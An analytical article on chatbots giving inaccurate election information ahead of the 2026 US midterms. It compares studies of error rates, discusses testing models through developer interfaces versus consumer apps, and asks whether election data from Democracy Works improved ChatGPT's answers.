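The Washington Post had chatbots write about 3,000 voter guides, which should list the races on a particular person's ballot and therefore depend on the voter's exact address. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an address 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. They therefore named the right district only about 41% of the time. One guide for a Missouri voter included a Senate race that was not taking place.

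The 48% that the article's subheading calls an "error rate" includes guides that left out the district. These do less harm than guides that name the wrong district, because the voter can see the gap and look the district up. About 11% of all the guides named the wrong district.

Few people seem to have depended on these answers. Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey from late October in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information. The true number may be higher, because the question probably did not prompt people to count the AI summaries they read above ordinary search results.

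### Testing the app or the model behind it

Voters use chatbots through an app or website, but researchers often test models through the developer interface, or API, which companies use to build a model into their own software. The API lets researchers send hundreds of questions automatically. Its answers may differ from those in the app, because a company can give its app instructions, filters and election features that the API lacks.

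ISD's researchers tested five of the six models this way. They tested Meta's chatbot by hand on its own website or app because Meta offered no similar interface, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others. The choice of interface matters particularly for Claude, because Anthropic's app shows a banner on election questions that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. The banner doesn't appear in the developer interface, and scoring only the text of the answers would leave it out anyway.

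Companies and researchers had the same dispute during the 2024 presidential primaries. For AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), more than 40 election officials and AI experts tested five models with 26 questions. One asked whether a voter in Texas could wear a hat with Donald Trump's campaign slogan to the polls. Texas bans clothing that promotes a candidate on the ballot, but none of the models answered correctly, and one claimed that state law did not prohibit political clothing at the polls.

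The testers used developer interfaces rather than consumer apps, and a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use the Llama 2 model directly for election questions. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, by Proof News, which was involved in the test, acknowledges that the apps might perform better or worse, but says many other companies build apps on these models, so voters may use them without knowing it.

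Both points are fair, but they concern different products. Testing through the developer interface shows what a voter might get from a small company's app that uses Claude or GPT, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's or OpenAI's own app. Researchers could largely settle the dispute by putting the same sample of questions to the developer interface and the companies' own apps on the same day. If the error rates matched, they could use the cheaper method for the rest.

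The 2024 test is too different from the 2026 ones to show how much chatbots have improved. It used models that are now long out of date and far fewer questions, which officials and experts chose. It does show that local exceptions were already a problem before chatbots routinely searched the web.

### Election data from Democracy Works

Democracy Works, the organisation that runs TurboVote, collects voting rules from the state and local offices responsible for them and updates its records as the rules change. Its Elections API lets other companies' software request the data for a particular place.

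OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it would use this data in ChatGPT from the autumn, and on 20 October it reported that the system was live in the United States "across languages". The data covers registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements, and the answers include links to official sources. ChatGPT also received live vote counts from the Associated Press after the polls closed.

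As with the dated archive of German statutes, the advantage over an ordinary web search is that someone has already worked out which version of a rule is current. The answer then depends on whether the organisation's staff recorded the rule correctly.

Luis Lozada, the chief executive of Democracy Works, makes a similar argument in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026). He adds that taking data from the responsible office reduces the risk of repeating information that a malicious website has altered. Lozada is describing his own organisation's product, and he explains how the data should help but doesn't measure how much it does.

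The data may not cover every question that caused trouble in June. A database can easily store a registration deadline or a polling place, but the effect of a court ruling on undated envelopes, or the right polling place for an Ohio voter who has moved, may need an explanation with conditions. A chatbot would then have to rely on a web search for the hardest questions.

Anthropic also worked with Democracy Works, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. Anthropic's TurboVote banner stays correct even when the answer below it is wrong, but it helps only voters who follow the link. Google switched to lists of links, which avoided false statements in its summaries but left voters to find the answer themselves. When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, it mentioned improving accuracy, publishers' concerns and making it easier to earn money from AI search. Google's reasons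 remain unclear, because a chatbot's explanation is poor evidence of its developer's motives.

### Did the new data make answers more accurate?

The obvious way to find out is to compare ChatGPT's answers before and after October. The available studies differ too much for that:

| Study and date | Questions | What counted as a fault | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | Three basic questions, six states | Any false claim | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
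| States United, early 2026 | A longer list, three states | Any false claim | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 15 questions per state, ten states, in English | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | 29% |
| The same answers | The same questions | Outdated or wrong only | 12% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Common searches about voting | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |

States United asked mostly basic questions, while ISD looked for rules that had recently changed, so the table doesn't show that chatbots were perfect in the winter and then got worse. Averaging the rates would also be misleading. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher rate from another study, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. That study asked about the news, including politics and foreign affairs,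 so its figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots get a registration deadline right.

The results for ChatGPT alone are also hard to compare. In June, 11% of GPT-5.5's English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong. In October, about 10% of ChatGPT's answers on voting were outdated or wrong. The similar figures don't show that the new data had no effect. The June test used the model through the developer interface, which may not include features that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT, and it used different questions and a stricter standard. The October sample may also contain answers from before the data went live. OpenAI reported that the data was live on 20 October, and the group published its results on 26 October.

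Even a comparison with identical questions could mislead, because companies keep changing their models and search systems. Months before OpenAI added the data, ChatGPT's error rate in the States United tests had already fallen from 8.2% to zero. A similar fall in October could also have had causes other than the data.

OpenAI could run a much better test by asking ChatGPT the same questions on the same day, with the data switched on for half the attempts and off for the rest. The people scoring the answers wouldn't know which were which. To reliably detect a fall in errors from 10% to 5%, the test would need roughly 430 answers in each group, and ISD had only 150 English answers per model to ordinary questions. It would also need enough questions about recent changes, since a chatbot can often answer the others without the data.

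Outside researchers can't switch the data off, but they could compare how ChatGPT's answers about deadlines and about candidates' policies changed in the week the data arrived. If only the deadline answers improved, the data would be a likely reason. Other chatbots would make a poor comparison group because some may have received the same data. States United says that Democracy Works planned to supply it to the largest AI platforms.
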